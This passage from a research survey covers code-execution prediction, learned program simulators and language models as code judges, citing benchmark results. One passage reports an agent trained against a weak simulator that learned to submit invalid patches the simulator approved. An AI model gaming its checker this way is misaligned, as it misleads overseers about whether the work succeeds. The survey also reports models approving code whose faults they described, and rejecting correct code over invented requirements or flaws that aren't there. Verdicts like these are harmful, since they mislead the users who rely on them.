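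Newer trace collections cover more than Python. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) recorded 1.3 million programs in 14 languages, after discarding about three quarters of their candidates because the traces were empty or differed between identical runs. They also built a test, TraceEval, from the 75 hardest remaining cases in each language. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reproduced only 5.6 percent of these traces exactly without tools, but this figure is weak evidence about typical programs because the cases were chosen for difficulty. On a looser measure of overlap with the real trace, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 15.4 percent, compared with 9.5 for Gemma 3 27B and 30.8 for Claude.

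### Does better prediction mean better software work?

To measure what each kind of data contributed, the CodeGen Team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. All of them had the same general training on 6 trillion tokens, followed by training on another trillion tokens in different mixtures. The team then added three kinds of data in turn: records of code changes from GitHub (pull requests), Python execution traces, and records of an agent using a computer to fix software. The scores are percentages.

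| Data added | CRUXEval, predict output | CRUXEval, predict input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| All three | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on execution traces improved output prediction, the task most like the training data, by 29 points. It helped much less with the reverse task of finding an input that gives a stated output, and it left the share of resolved software issues essentially unchanged.

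The difference between 18.6 and 18.4 percent is one problem out of 500. With so few problems, chance could hide a real gain or loss of several points. But the team's other measurements also show almost no effect. They scored how well each model predicted text, with lower scores being better. Training on traces changed the score from 0.55 to 0.54 on correct patches and from 0.37 to 0.38 on records of agents solving the problems.

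One likely reason is that an agent on SWE-bench can run the code, so it has less need to predict the result. It must also find the right files and decide what to change, which a trace doesn't teach. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites the ablation as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from agents' overall performance.

One ablation can't settle the question for larger models or for agents that can't run code. The software scores were also measured before reinforcement learning, during which a model might learn to use its predictions. And the team only added traces to pull requests, without also testing the full mixture with traces removed, so the table can't show whether the agent records would have helped as much without the traces.

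Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, ran a broader but much smaller test. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on program repair, with traces in five formats or with no traces. No format was consistently better. For DeepSeek-Coder, the repair score was 39.2 percent without traces and between 37.0 and 40.5 percent with them. Even output prediction hardly changed, at 56.6 percent without traces and between 54.2 and 58.1 percent with them. The repair data with traces came to only 20 to 33 million tokens. As they define the task, the model receives the trace and learns to write the fix, so it gets less practice than CWM did at predicting what code does when it runs.

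The best evidence that simulation can help a model write code comes from *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, in which researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained CWM further on contest problems. The original CWM correctly predicted only 57.7 percent of the outputs of its own CodeContests solutions. Reinforcement learning on output prediction and problem solving together raised this to 80.2 percent. The model could then write a program, simulate it on the sample tests, and decide whether to submit or repair it. It didn't see the expected outputs during the simulation, so it couldn't copy them.

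The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version that ran the sample tests for real. The scores are pass@1.

| Feedback on the sample tests | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Simulated | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Real | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulation produced about half the gain of real runs, but only after the extra training. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the original CWM, its scores fell by 4.8 and 7.4 points. Scores for Qwen3-32B, an ordinary reasoning model, fell by 10.6 and 20.1 points. The trained model still struggles to multiply large numbers or compute logarithms, and the researchers tested it only on problems that fit in one file.

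### Skipping ahead with a neural debugger

A full trace uses tokens on every step, even those nobody needs. Programmers avoid this with a debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and show the variables there. In March 2026, Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger. They rearranged CWM's traces into a tree of function calls and sampled random debugger commands, such as stepping into a function, stepping over it, running to its return or running to a breakpoint. The model had to predict the state after each command. In the example above, if the breakpoint is at `return total`, the model has to predict total = 6 without writing out the loop.

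They fine-tuned CWM and trained small models from scratch. The table gives the models' CRUXEval scores when a single command had to produce the answer.

| Model | Training tokens | Input | Output, run to return | Output, breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 50 billion | 40.7 | 34.4 | 44.9 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 150 billion | 53.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned CWM | 50 billion | 66.5 | 77.9 | 83.2 |

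The original CWM scored 58.1 percent when it jumped straight to the return value, so the new training added about 20 points. The breakpoint scores are higher because the command includes the text of the return line, which identifies where the function will end. One jump scored 83.2 percent, less than 5 points below a complete trace.

Predictions are still less accurate when the model has to skip more intermediate states. Beck and colleagues included some of these states in the prompt and varied how many the last command required the model to skip. Accuracy fell as that number rose, and it fell faster for the small model. When a model attempted the same prediction several times, it was more likely that at least one attempt was right.

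Most errors were in variable values, while the models predicted the next line reliably. This fits Rahmani's finding about long runs, because even a rare mistake about the next line can make all the later predictions wrong. Beck and colleagues tested only predictions of inputs and outputs, so it is still unknown whether such a debugger would help an agent repair programs.

### When is a learned simulator worth using?

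Running an ordinary Python function takes less computation than generating hundreds of tokens to predict its output, and it gives the exact result. A learned simulator would be useful mainly for programs that are slow, incomplete or hard to set up. A project may depend on dozens of other packages, or an agent may lack permission to run anything.

Machine-learning experiments are a good example because one run can take hours. Ko, Wang and colleagues (*MLE-World*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on nearly 500,000 recorded runs to predict a program's error messages, training log and final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9 percent of new programs, compared with 41.1 percent for the best general model they tested. The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, which makes prediction easier. Copying the score of the most similar training program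 came within 5 percent of the true score 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent for the trained model.

An agent can use these predictions to compare four candidate programs and run at most one. Ko and colleagues' system runs the chosen program if the simulator's confidence is low or the program's predicted score is a new best. With this system, the agent's average results improved by up to 22.1 percent while it spent less time on real runs. The system never runs programs predicted to time out, so errors in those predictions go undetected. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier predict-then-verify system converged six times as fast as agents that rely on execution and outperformed them by 6 percent.

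Simulation reduces performance more in software repair. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a model to predict the results of running programs and tests, in place of the prepared environments in which agents normally run a project's code. The agents still read and edited real files. The same agent resolved 68.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues with real feedback and 60.2 percent with the best simulator. That simulator was also given the correct patch, which no user would have for a new bug.

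A second model predicted whether the final patch would pass the tests. It was right 77 percent of the time, but 22 percent of the patches it approved failed. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent against a weaker version that predicted the result without reasoning first, the agent began to submit short, invalid patches that the simulator wrongly approved. Simulated runs did work well as training examples. Agents trained on them resolved 52.2 percent of issues, compared with 51.4 percent for agents trained on the same number of real runs.

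Running a program in an interpreter gives the exact result for that run only. It doesn't show what would happen on other inputs, and waiting can't establish that a program will never stop. The CodeGen Team tested whether CWM could judge if programs stop, using 230 small programs, half of which never finish on some input. With reasoning, CWM judged 94 percent correctly, but so did Qwen3-32B, so the result isn't evidence that trace training helps. A single run also can't work backwards from an output to a possible input, but a model can propose an input and the interpreter can check it.

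## Why do models accept code that is wrong?

A model can predict the output of working programs well and still approve faulty ones, because guessing the output from the code's purpose is reliable only when the code works. To study this, researchers need programs that look right but are wrong, and language models write many of them.

### Counterfeit programs

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, called such programs counterfeits. (The lead author, Alex Gu, also led the work on CRUXEval.) A counterfeit is a wrong program that a model produces in ordinary sampling and that passes some weak check. One of their examples should multiply the last digits of two numbers:

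```python
def multiply(a, b):
    return a % 10 * b % 10
```

Python evaluates this line from left to right, so it multiplies the last digit of `a` by the whole of `b` and keeps only the last digit of the result. For 148 and 412, it gives 6 instead of 16. The answer is right when the product of the two last digits is below 10, so the program passes those tests. Brackets around `b % 10` would fix it.

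Gu and colleagues collected counterfeits by sampling up to 200 programs per problem from Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. The problems came from HumanEval, the interview-practice site LeetCode, and ODEX, a benchmark that covers many Python libraries. The researchers then discarded obvious failures. A wrong HumanEval program had to pass at least 10 percent of the extended tests, a LeetCode program had to finish without crashing, and an ODEX program only had to be valid Python of under 500 characters. For each problem they kept five correct programs and five counterfeits, which made 12 sets of 360 to 1,190 programs.

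The models then had to classify each program as meeting its specification or not, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent. Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored about 60 percent, and they did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits because they tended to approve everything. GPT-4 scored about 80 percent and did not have this bias.

In the execution task, the researchers removed the problem statement and asked what each program returned on a simple input. The prompt told the models to give the actual output even if the function was incorrect. For the open models, it also included an example function called `add_one` that adds 2, with 19 as the right answer for an input of 17. Accuracy still dropped sharply on inputs where a counterfeit gave a wrong result. The models frequently answered with what a correct program would return, sometimes more often than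 they gave the true output, though GPT-4 made this mistake less often than the others.

For the repair task, Gu and colleagues told a model only that its program had failed hidden tests, and asked it to explain the fault and fix it. They compared the success rate of repair with that of writing a new program from scratch. Repair compared best for DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, where it did better on 35 of 81 problems. In every other setting, it did worse on a large majority of problems.

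Models did no worse on their own counterfeits than on those of other models, and counterfeits from strong models were no harder to detect than those from weak ones. How easily a model could solve a problem was also almost unrelated to how well it judged programs for that problem. The counterfeits all came from open models of the time, not from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which Gu and colleagues tested on only some of the sets.

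### Tracing the intended program

One of GPT-4's errors in the execution task involved a function that should check whether brackets are balanced. Here it is with the second half shortened:

```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
    depth = 0
    for ch in brackets:
        depth += 1 if ch == "(" else -1
        if depth < 0:
            return False
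    return depth == 0
```

In the call `correct_bracketing('()')`, the string contains a closing bracket, so the first test succeeds and the function returns False without running the lines below. GPT-4 noted the closing bracket but wrote that, because it came only after an opening one, the condition "does not lead to a return of False at this point". But the test doesn't depend on the order of the brackets. If that line is skipped, the rest of the function counts up to 1, back down to 0, and returns True, which is what a correct bracket checker returns for `()`.

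In another case, a function is meant to sort the items at even positions in a list and leave the others in place. Its last step pairs the two groups with `zip`, which stops when the shorter group runs out, so [1, 2, 3] comes back as [1, 2]. GPT-4 correctly explained that `zip` stops early but then gave the output as [1, 2, 3].

Comments can also mislead a model. One function searches a sorted list for a number that occurs at least as many times as its value, but according to the comment above the test, the count must equal the value. For [4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 4], the code returns 1, since 1 occurs twice. GPT-4 followed the comment and answered 4, which occurs exactly four times.

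### Overlooked and excused errors

Gu and colleagues also read the reasoning that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote before approving counterfeits. Sometimes the model had overlooked part of the requirement. One program had to check that every "<" had a corresponding ">", but it only counted the two symbols, so it would accept "><". GPT-3.5 approved it, reasoning that equal counts meant every bracket had a partner. When GPT-3.5 wrote the function itself, it did require the closing bracket to come after the opening one.

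In other cases the model got the requirement right but missed a small mistake in the code. In one problem, the task is to find numbers whose square can be cut into pieces that add up to the original number. For example, 36 squared is 1296, and 1 + 29 + 6 = 36. GPT-4 judged correct a program that stops as soon as the pieces add up to the original number, even if digits are left over. The program therefore accepts 37, whose square is 1369, because it adds 1 and 36 and ignores the final 9.

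GPT-4 also found errors and excused them. One program for counting consonants listed only lowercase letters. GPT-4 noted that it would not count capital consonants, then approved it on the assumption that the input was all lowercase, although the program failed one of the examples. Another function had to find the largest number below n that divides n. GPT-4 noted that the function returns nothing for n = 1 and dismissed this as unimportant. It missed that the function also returns nothing for every prime number, where the answer should be 1.

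### Does the look of the code sway the verdict?

The proposed cause is that models rely on what names, comments and familiar patterns suggest a program is for, instead of following its code. The examples fit this explanation well. The problem statement had been removed, so the models could learn the intended behaviour only from the code, which still contained names like `correct_bracketing`. But Gu and colleagues didn't test the cause directly, for instance by renaming the functions to see whether the errors became rarer.

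Some of the errors could also be simple copying mistakes. In one trace, GPT-4 had to append 6, 8 and 3 to the list [5, 8, 6] and wrote [5, 8, 6, 8, 3], leaving out a 6. A correct program would have built that list, so GPT-4 may have imagined correct code running, but it may also have just miscopied the numbers.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, July 2025) gives indirect evidence that the appearance of code affects whether models accept it. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, most of which the same models had written. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted 50 percent of the wrong Java functions and 35 percent of the wrong Python ones. It overrated its own code compared with code from other models, but only by a negligible amount.

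The researchers then took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted and made two altered versions of each. They injected a bug into one version, and GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88 percent of these. In the other they changed only the form, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21 percent of these in Java and 36 percent in Python, although they behaved exactly like the originals. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since the researchers did not retest the unchanged functions.

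GPT-4-turbo was therefore much better at catching injected bugs than at catching the mistakes models make themselves. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made a closer comparison in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. For each of 42 circuits, it pairs a faulty version written by a language model with one containing a single injected change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models judged both versions, and they accepted the model-written faults in 28 of 504 judgments and the injected ones in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that this is because an injected change alters one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of fault may differ in other ways too.

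Many false acceptances have causes other than failed simulation. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of these acceptances from all eight judges and attributed 37 percent to bugs that the judge should have caught. In another 32 percent the judge lacked information about the surrounding code, and in 27 percent the requirement was ambiguous. A model could make the last two kinds of error even if it traced every line perfectly.

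### Rejecting correct code

Models also reject correct code. GPT-4-turbo recognised only 72 percent of the correct Java functions and 46 percent of the correct Python ones. Crupi and colleagues examined false rejections by all eight judges and found that the most common reason, at 33 percent, was that the judge had flagged statements that weren't in the function or wrongly listed features as missing.

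*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, August 2025) tested three models on correct programs only. The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP (a collection of basic Python exercises) and QuixBugs (a set of classic algorithms). The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a fix. On HumanEval, GPT-4o recognised 52.4 percent of the programs as correct with the shortest prompt, 22.0 percent when it also had to explain, and 11.0 percent with the longest prompt. Between the shortest and longest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78.0 to 67.0 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 59.1 to 53.0 percent.

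Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that asked the model to describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. This raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval to 85.4 percent. The test contained only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100 percent. The higher score therefore doesn't show whether the prompt improved the model's judgement or only made it more lenient.

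Jin and Chen added wrong programs in a later paper, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), which paired each correct program with a buggy one and tested five models. The table gives the models' error rates on HumanEval, in percent.

| Model | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, full prompt | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
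| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 5.5 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 84.1 |

With the full prompt, every model accepted fewer wrong programs and rejected more correct ones. For GPT-4o, the change prevented 4 false acceptances and added 77 false rejections. The opposite happened when Mistral had to explain its verdict but not propose a fix. Its false acceptances rose from 6.7 to 14.6 percent, and its false rejections fell from 35.9 to 31.1 percent.

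We can picture the model as giving each program a score for how likely it is to be wrong, and rejecting programs that score above a threshold. A prompt that lowers the threshold makes the model catch more bugs and raise more false alarms, but doesn't make it any better at telling good code from bad. The pattern doesn't always hold. On QuixBugs, the full prompt made Llama catch fewer bugs and raise more false alarms.

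Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code, grouping them by the main complaint. In nearly half, the model claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1 percent it added a requirement that the problem didn't contain, in 13.2 percent it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal", and in 11.7 percent it misread the problem.

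### Verdict first, reasons second

In Jin and Chen's prompts, the verdict comes before the explanation, so a model can't use the explanation to reach the verdict unless it has already reasoned in a separate step. The request for an explanation may itself be what changes the answer, since a prompt that asks for faults and fixes suggests that there are faults to find.

Mahmud directly tested the order of the verdict and the reason on three models that normally give short answers. Putting the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit but still give the verdict first lowered it by 1 point. Telling them to trace the circuit and put the reason first raised it by 11 to 16 points, mainly because the models rejected fewer correct circuits.

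When models gave their verdict first, their reasoning sometimes contradicted it. Google's Gemma 4 approved one circuit, then concluded that it was faulty because it computed XOR when the specification required the opposite operation, XNOR. Mahmud found 15 answers in which the reasoning contradicted the verdict. The models got all 15 right when they gave their reasons first.

Jin and Chen found similar contradictions, using GPT-4o to identify them. Of 147 contradictory answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 88 percent approved the code and then described a fault in it. GPT-4o gave 61 contradictory answers, and in 93 percent of them it rejected code that its own explanation supported. A user who reads only Gemini's verdict would miss the fault it described.

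### Newer models and better labels

Models from late 2026 accept far fewer wrong programs in tests of this kind. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated Jin and Chen's study in November with six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models accepted 1.0 percent of the buggy programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8 percent with the full prompt. False rejections rose from 10.6 percent with only a verdict to 16.0 percent with the full prompt.

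Farrag also checked the labels marking programs as correct. The MBPP tests in the original study contained assertions that never ran, so every function that loaded passed. The study's 533 pairs covered only 91 problems, so one wrong label could count several times. After Farrag removed the programs that failed stronger tests, 79 of the remaining "correct" programs still failed on valid inputs, some only with extreme numbers. Many rejections counted as false were therefore right. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7 percent when the models gave only a verdict and 5.9 percent with the full prompt. These figures may be slightly too low because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs the models had rejected.

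Faulty labels don't explain the whole improvement. With the original labels and scoring, the new models rejected 14.9 percent of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, compared with an average of 41.9 percent for the five older models. The models, their settings and the way Farrag accessed them all changed at once, so how much of the improvement came from better models is unknown. Larger models did better. With the full prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8 percent of the programs that had passed the stronger tests, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6 percent.

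Mahmud's results on circuits show the same imbalance. On 114 pairs, 11 of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5 percent of the faulty circuits, and the exception, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 26.3 percent. False rejection rates ranged from 1.8 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8 percent for GPT-4.1. Labels also affected the count of false acceptances. Mahmud had removed six other pairs whose "faulty" circuit failed only because of quirks in the simulator, and those six accounted for half of all the apparent false acceptances.

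A model can also make a correct rejection for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 percent of the faulty circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent. Together, the 12 models named the real defect in 94 percent of their correct rejections.

Farrag and Mahmud report low rates of false acceptance, but neither study tested whether current models recognise mistakes made by current models, as a system that checks its own code must. Most of Farrag's buggy programs contain a planted fault, which models tend to catch more easily than their own mistakes. Most of Mahmud's faulty circuits came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a much older model.

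### What an approval is worth

Three numbers determine how much an approval should reassure a user. The first, p, is the share of correct programs among all those the model judges. The true acceptance rate, a, is the share of correct programs that the model accepts, and the false acceptance rate, b, is the share of wrong programs that it accepts.

Out of all the programs, a share pa are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b are wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted program is correct is the first share divided by the sum of both:

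$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs are correct (p = 0.6), and the model accepts correct programs with probability a = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability b = 0.6. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, this model would judge 65 percent of them correctly, a little better than the weaker models in the counterfeit study. Here it accepts 540 correct programs and 240 wrong ones, so 69 percent of the accepted programs are correct, compared with 60 percent before the check. If b falls to 0.1, the model accepts only 40 wrong programs, and 93 percent of the accepted ones are correct.

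The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

An approval multiplies the odds that the program is correct by a/b. If a model accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, this ratio is 1 and its approval provides no information, even if it accepts every correct program. The starting odds matter just as much. On hard problems where only 20 percent of the programs are correct, a judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 is right in 69 percent of its approvals, the same share as the much weaker judge on the easier problems.

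The next table applies the formula to some of the measured rates, with p = 0.6 in every row. The tests used different programs, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Judge | a | b | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Python (Crupi and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 66% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Java (Crupi and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only (Jin and Chen) | 0.74 | 0.024 | 98% |
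| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full prompt (Jin and Chen) | 0.64 | 0.006 | 99% |
| Six newer models, verdict only (Farrag) | 0.89 | 0.010 | 99% |

If a user accepted every program, 60 percent of them would be correct. The programs that GPT-4-turbo approves are correct barely more often than that. The full prompt makes Claude's approval slightly more reliable, but Claude then rejects 36 percent of the correct programs instead of 26 percent.

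The share of rejections that are wrong also depends on how common bugs are, and it rises as bugs become rarer. With the full prompt and corrected labels, Farrag estimates that 12.1 percent of rejections would be wrong if 30 percent of programs had bugs, and 34.7 percent if only 10 percent did.

### Asking the same model again

A natural way to compensate for an unreliable judge is to ask it several times. Suppose the judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 checks a program three times. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept a correct program all three times with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a wrong one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. With p = 0.6, a program accepted three times would have an 84 percent chance of being correct, compared with 69 percent after one acceptance.

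But b = 0.6 can also mean that the model always accepts 60 percent of the wrong programs and always rejects the other 40 percent. If its verdicts on correct programs are also fixed, the second and third acceptances add no information, and the probability stays at 69 percent. Repeated checks tend to fail together because they share the model, its reading of the requirement and the misleading cues in the code.

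Real models seem closer to this second case. Mahmud drew five answers per circuit from each of three models, with random variation switched on. The models gave the same verdict all five times on 93 to 94 percent of the circuits, and taking the majority verdict never improved accuracy. In the counterfeit study, the open models scored about 60 percent even though each verdict was the majority of ten answers.

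In Farrag's data, when a model rejected a program labelled correct, it usually rejected it again on a second attempt. This happened in 139 of 167 cases (83 percent), while the models rejected no more than about 16 percent of such programs overall. Some of the rejected programs may have been defective, which would make a second rejection likely. The other 28 rejections were not repeated, so the answers are not completely fixed.

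A different model's judgment is somewhat more independent, but both models can be wrong in the same cases. Gu and colleagues found that counterfeits from one model were generally hard for the others too. In Mahmud's test, a majority vote among three models from different companies classified 97.4 percent of the circuits correctly, the same as the best single model.

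## How does missing a case differ from misjudging the code?

A model can approve a faulty program because it missed a case (a specification error) or misjudged one (a verification error). Studies of models as judges usually count both as false acceptances because they record only the verdict.

### Where each error arises

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list. The user wants the middle item of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle items if the list has an even length. Something can go wrong at each step between what the user wants and the model's verdict on the code.

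| Step | What goes wrong | Median example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to request | The wording allows several meanings | The user writes only "return the median" |
| Request to plan | A required case or behaviour never comes up (specification error) | The plan doesn't mention even-length lists |
| Plan to code | The code doesn't follow the plan | The plan says to average two items, and the code returns one of them |
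| Code to verdict | The model misjudges a case it considered (verification error) | The code returns 3, and the model reports 2.5 |

A mismatch between plan and code is an ordinary programming mistake. It leads to a verification error only if the model then misjudges the result. Lee and Huang's term "Specification Gap" can also mislead, because the gap is in the model's plan, and the user's request may be complete.

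### One bug, two routes

This function has a bug that can get past a model in either way:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down, and Python counts list positions from 0. For [1, 2, 3] the function returns the item at position 1, which is 2, the correct median. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns the item at position 2, which is 3. The usual definition gives a median of 2.5.

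Suppose the model never considers even-length lists. It checks [3, 1, 2], [5] and [7, 7, 1], correctly expects 2, 5 and 7, traces all three without a mistake, and approves the function. If it runs the function instead of tracing it, all three tests also pass.

Now suppose the plan does include [1, 2, 3, 4], with 2.5 as the expected answer, but the model leaves out the code for averaging. When it traces the function, it reasons that the length is even, averages 2 and 3, and reports 2.5, although actually running the code would return 3. It has traced the intended program instead of the one it wrote, as GPT-4 did with the bracket checker.

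| | Model imagines the run | Computer runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Even-length lists not considered** | Bug missed, though every trace is accurate | Bug missed, and every test passes |
| **[1, 2, 3, 4] considered, 2.5 expected** | Bug missed if the trace reports 2.5, caught if it reports 3 | Bug caught |

The same line of code is at fault in every cell, so the two errors differ only in the process that let the bug through. A researcher can't tell from the finished program which one occurred. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) classified faulty programs by GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder. A missing condition accounted for 14.2 percent of the mistakes and a wrong condition for 15.7 percent. In their scheme, the bug in the median function would count as a missing condition whether or not the model ever thought of even lengths. To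 tell the two errors apart, a researcher also needs the plan, the tests and the traces.

### What counts as considering a case?

Running the code doesn't help with a case that nobody tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how many bugs get through for this reason. Two Claude models wrote small functions from short requests that left some edge cases unstated. One of the eight tasks was to compute a median, and its full specification had four rules: sort first, take the middle item for odd lengths, average the two middle items for even lengths, and raise an error for an empty list.

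Thirty of 48 programs had bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same number of tests under each of several instructions, and the researchers ran all the tests.

| What the test writer received | Bugs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request only | 0 |
| The request, with an instruction to split the task into behaviours and test each | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
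| The request and the full specification in one paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

Every test was actually run, so imagined runs can't explain the misses. But not all of the misses were the test writer's fault. One task asked for a function that limits a number to a given range. The function had to raise an error if the lower limit was above the upper one, but the request didn't mention this. Haeri and Ghelichi deliberately chose tasks with such omissions. On eight other tasks, where the algorithm was the hard part, they found no bugs in 45 programs.

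The three bugs missed with the full paragraph were all in a function that splits a sum of money. The test writer had the relevant rule but didn't use it to write tests that exposed them. Another task was to cut a list into chunks of a given size, with the rule that the size must be at least 1. The test writer tried a size of 0, which already raised an error, and missed that a size of −1 did not.

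The same thing can happen with the median. A tester who remembers even-length lists and tries [1, 2, 2, 5] will see the function return 2. That is correct because both middle items are 2, so the test doesn't expose the bug. This miss fits neither of Lee and Huang's categories well, since the tester knew the requirement and read the result correctly.

SolidCoder's planning prompt requires three edge cases before the plan: an empty or minimal input, the largest allowed input, and a special pattern or boundary value. An even-length list is not an obvious example of any of these, so a model could follow the prompt fully and still miss the median bug.

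### When the request is ambiguous

Some definitions of the median always return an item from the list. Python's standard library has separate functions for the three common versions, and for [1, 2, 3, 4] they return 2.5 (`median`), 2 (`median_low`) and 3 (`median_high`). The one-line function above is a correct `median_high` for any non-empty list, so whether it has a bug depends on which median the user meant.

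Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define this kind of ambiguity precisely. Let $\mathbb{I}(R)$ be the set of plausible interpretations of a request R, and let $F_I(x)$ be the output that interpretation I requires for input x. The request is ambiguous if two interpretations disagree on at least one input:

$$\exists\, I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R),\ \exists\, x:\quad F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

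The request "return the median" leaves open what the function should return for x = [1, 2, 3, 4]. Listing cases can turn up this input, and running the function shows that it returns 3, but neither establishes whether 3 is right. That has to come from the user or from something else in the project.

Yang and colleagues wrote ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks. One task is to write a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the function could drop every number that occurs twice and return [1, 3, 5], or keep one copy of each and return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. All the models they tested did worse on the ambiguous versions, and GPT-4's performance fell by more than 30 percent. Some loss is unavoidable, because a grader has to pick one reading and fail programs that follow another.

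The models often wrote programs with different behaviour for the same request. They noticed many of the ambiguities, but they also reported ambiguity too readily and could rarely find its source or resolve it. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), models recovered part of the loss when they received answers to clarifying questions before writing any code.

Ambiguity may explain many errors that look like carelessness. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder and traced 56 percent of the models' mistakes to misleading wording in the task. One task was to check whether two words "have the same characters". The model compared how often each letter occurred, but the task's author wanted to compare only which letters occurred, so "aab" and "ab" should have matched.

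### Finer divisions of the gap

Three studies from September and October 2026 divide the path from intent to code in other ways. The broadest division is by Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, who describe four gaps in software that an agent builds from a written specification:

- the requirement gap, between what people need and what the specification says;
- the conformance gap, between the specification and the program;
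- the evaluation gap, between the specification and the tests that the agent can see;
- the model gap, between the assumed operating conditions and the real ones.

They argue that checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. Hiding some of the tests from the agent closes the evaluation gap. Closing the requirement gap requires a person to approve what the checks must show, and closing the model gap requires evidence from actual use.

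A specification error in Lee and Huang's sense can contribute to two of these gaps. If an agent overlooks even-length lists, its program doesn't meet the specification and its own tests don't reveal the problem. None of the four gaps corresponds to verification error, because Sion and April assume that someone runs the tests.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces tests with a mathematical proof. A model turns a request into a formal specification and writes code for it. A separate program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification on every input the specification allows. The model no longer judges the code, so the main way an approval can mislead is that the specification leaves something out.

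Across four models and 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, the verifier accepted 71.0 percent of the programs, but 44.1 percent were both proved and based on a specification that covered every requirement. About 38 percent of the proofs therefore relied on an incomplete specification, though this figure may be too high because the automatic coverage check doesn't count clauses it can't interpret. In one case, a function had to return x if a flag was true and y otherwise. The model's specification covered only the true case, so a function that always returned x would have satisfied it.

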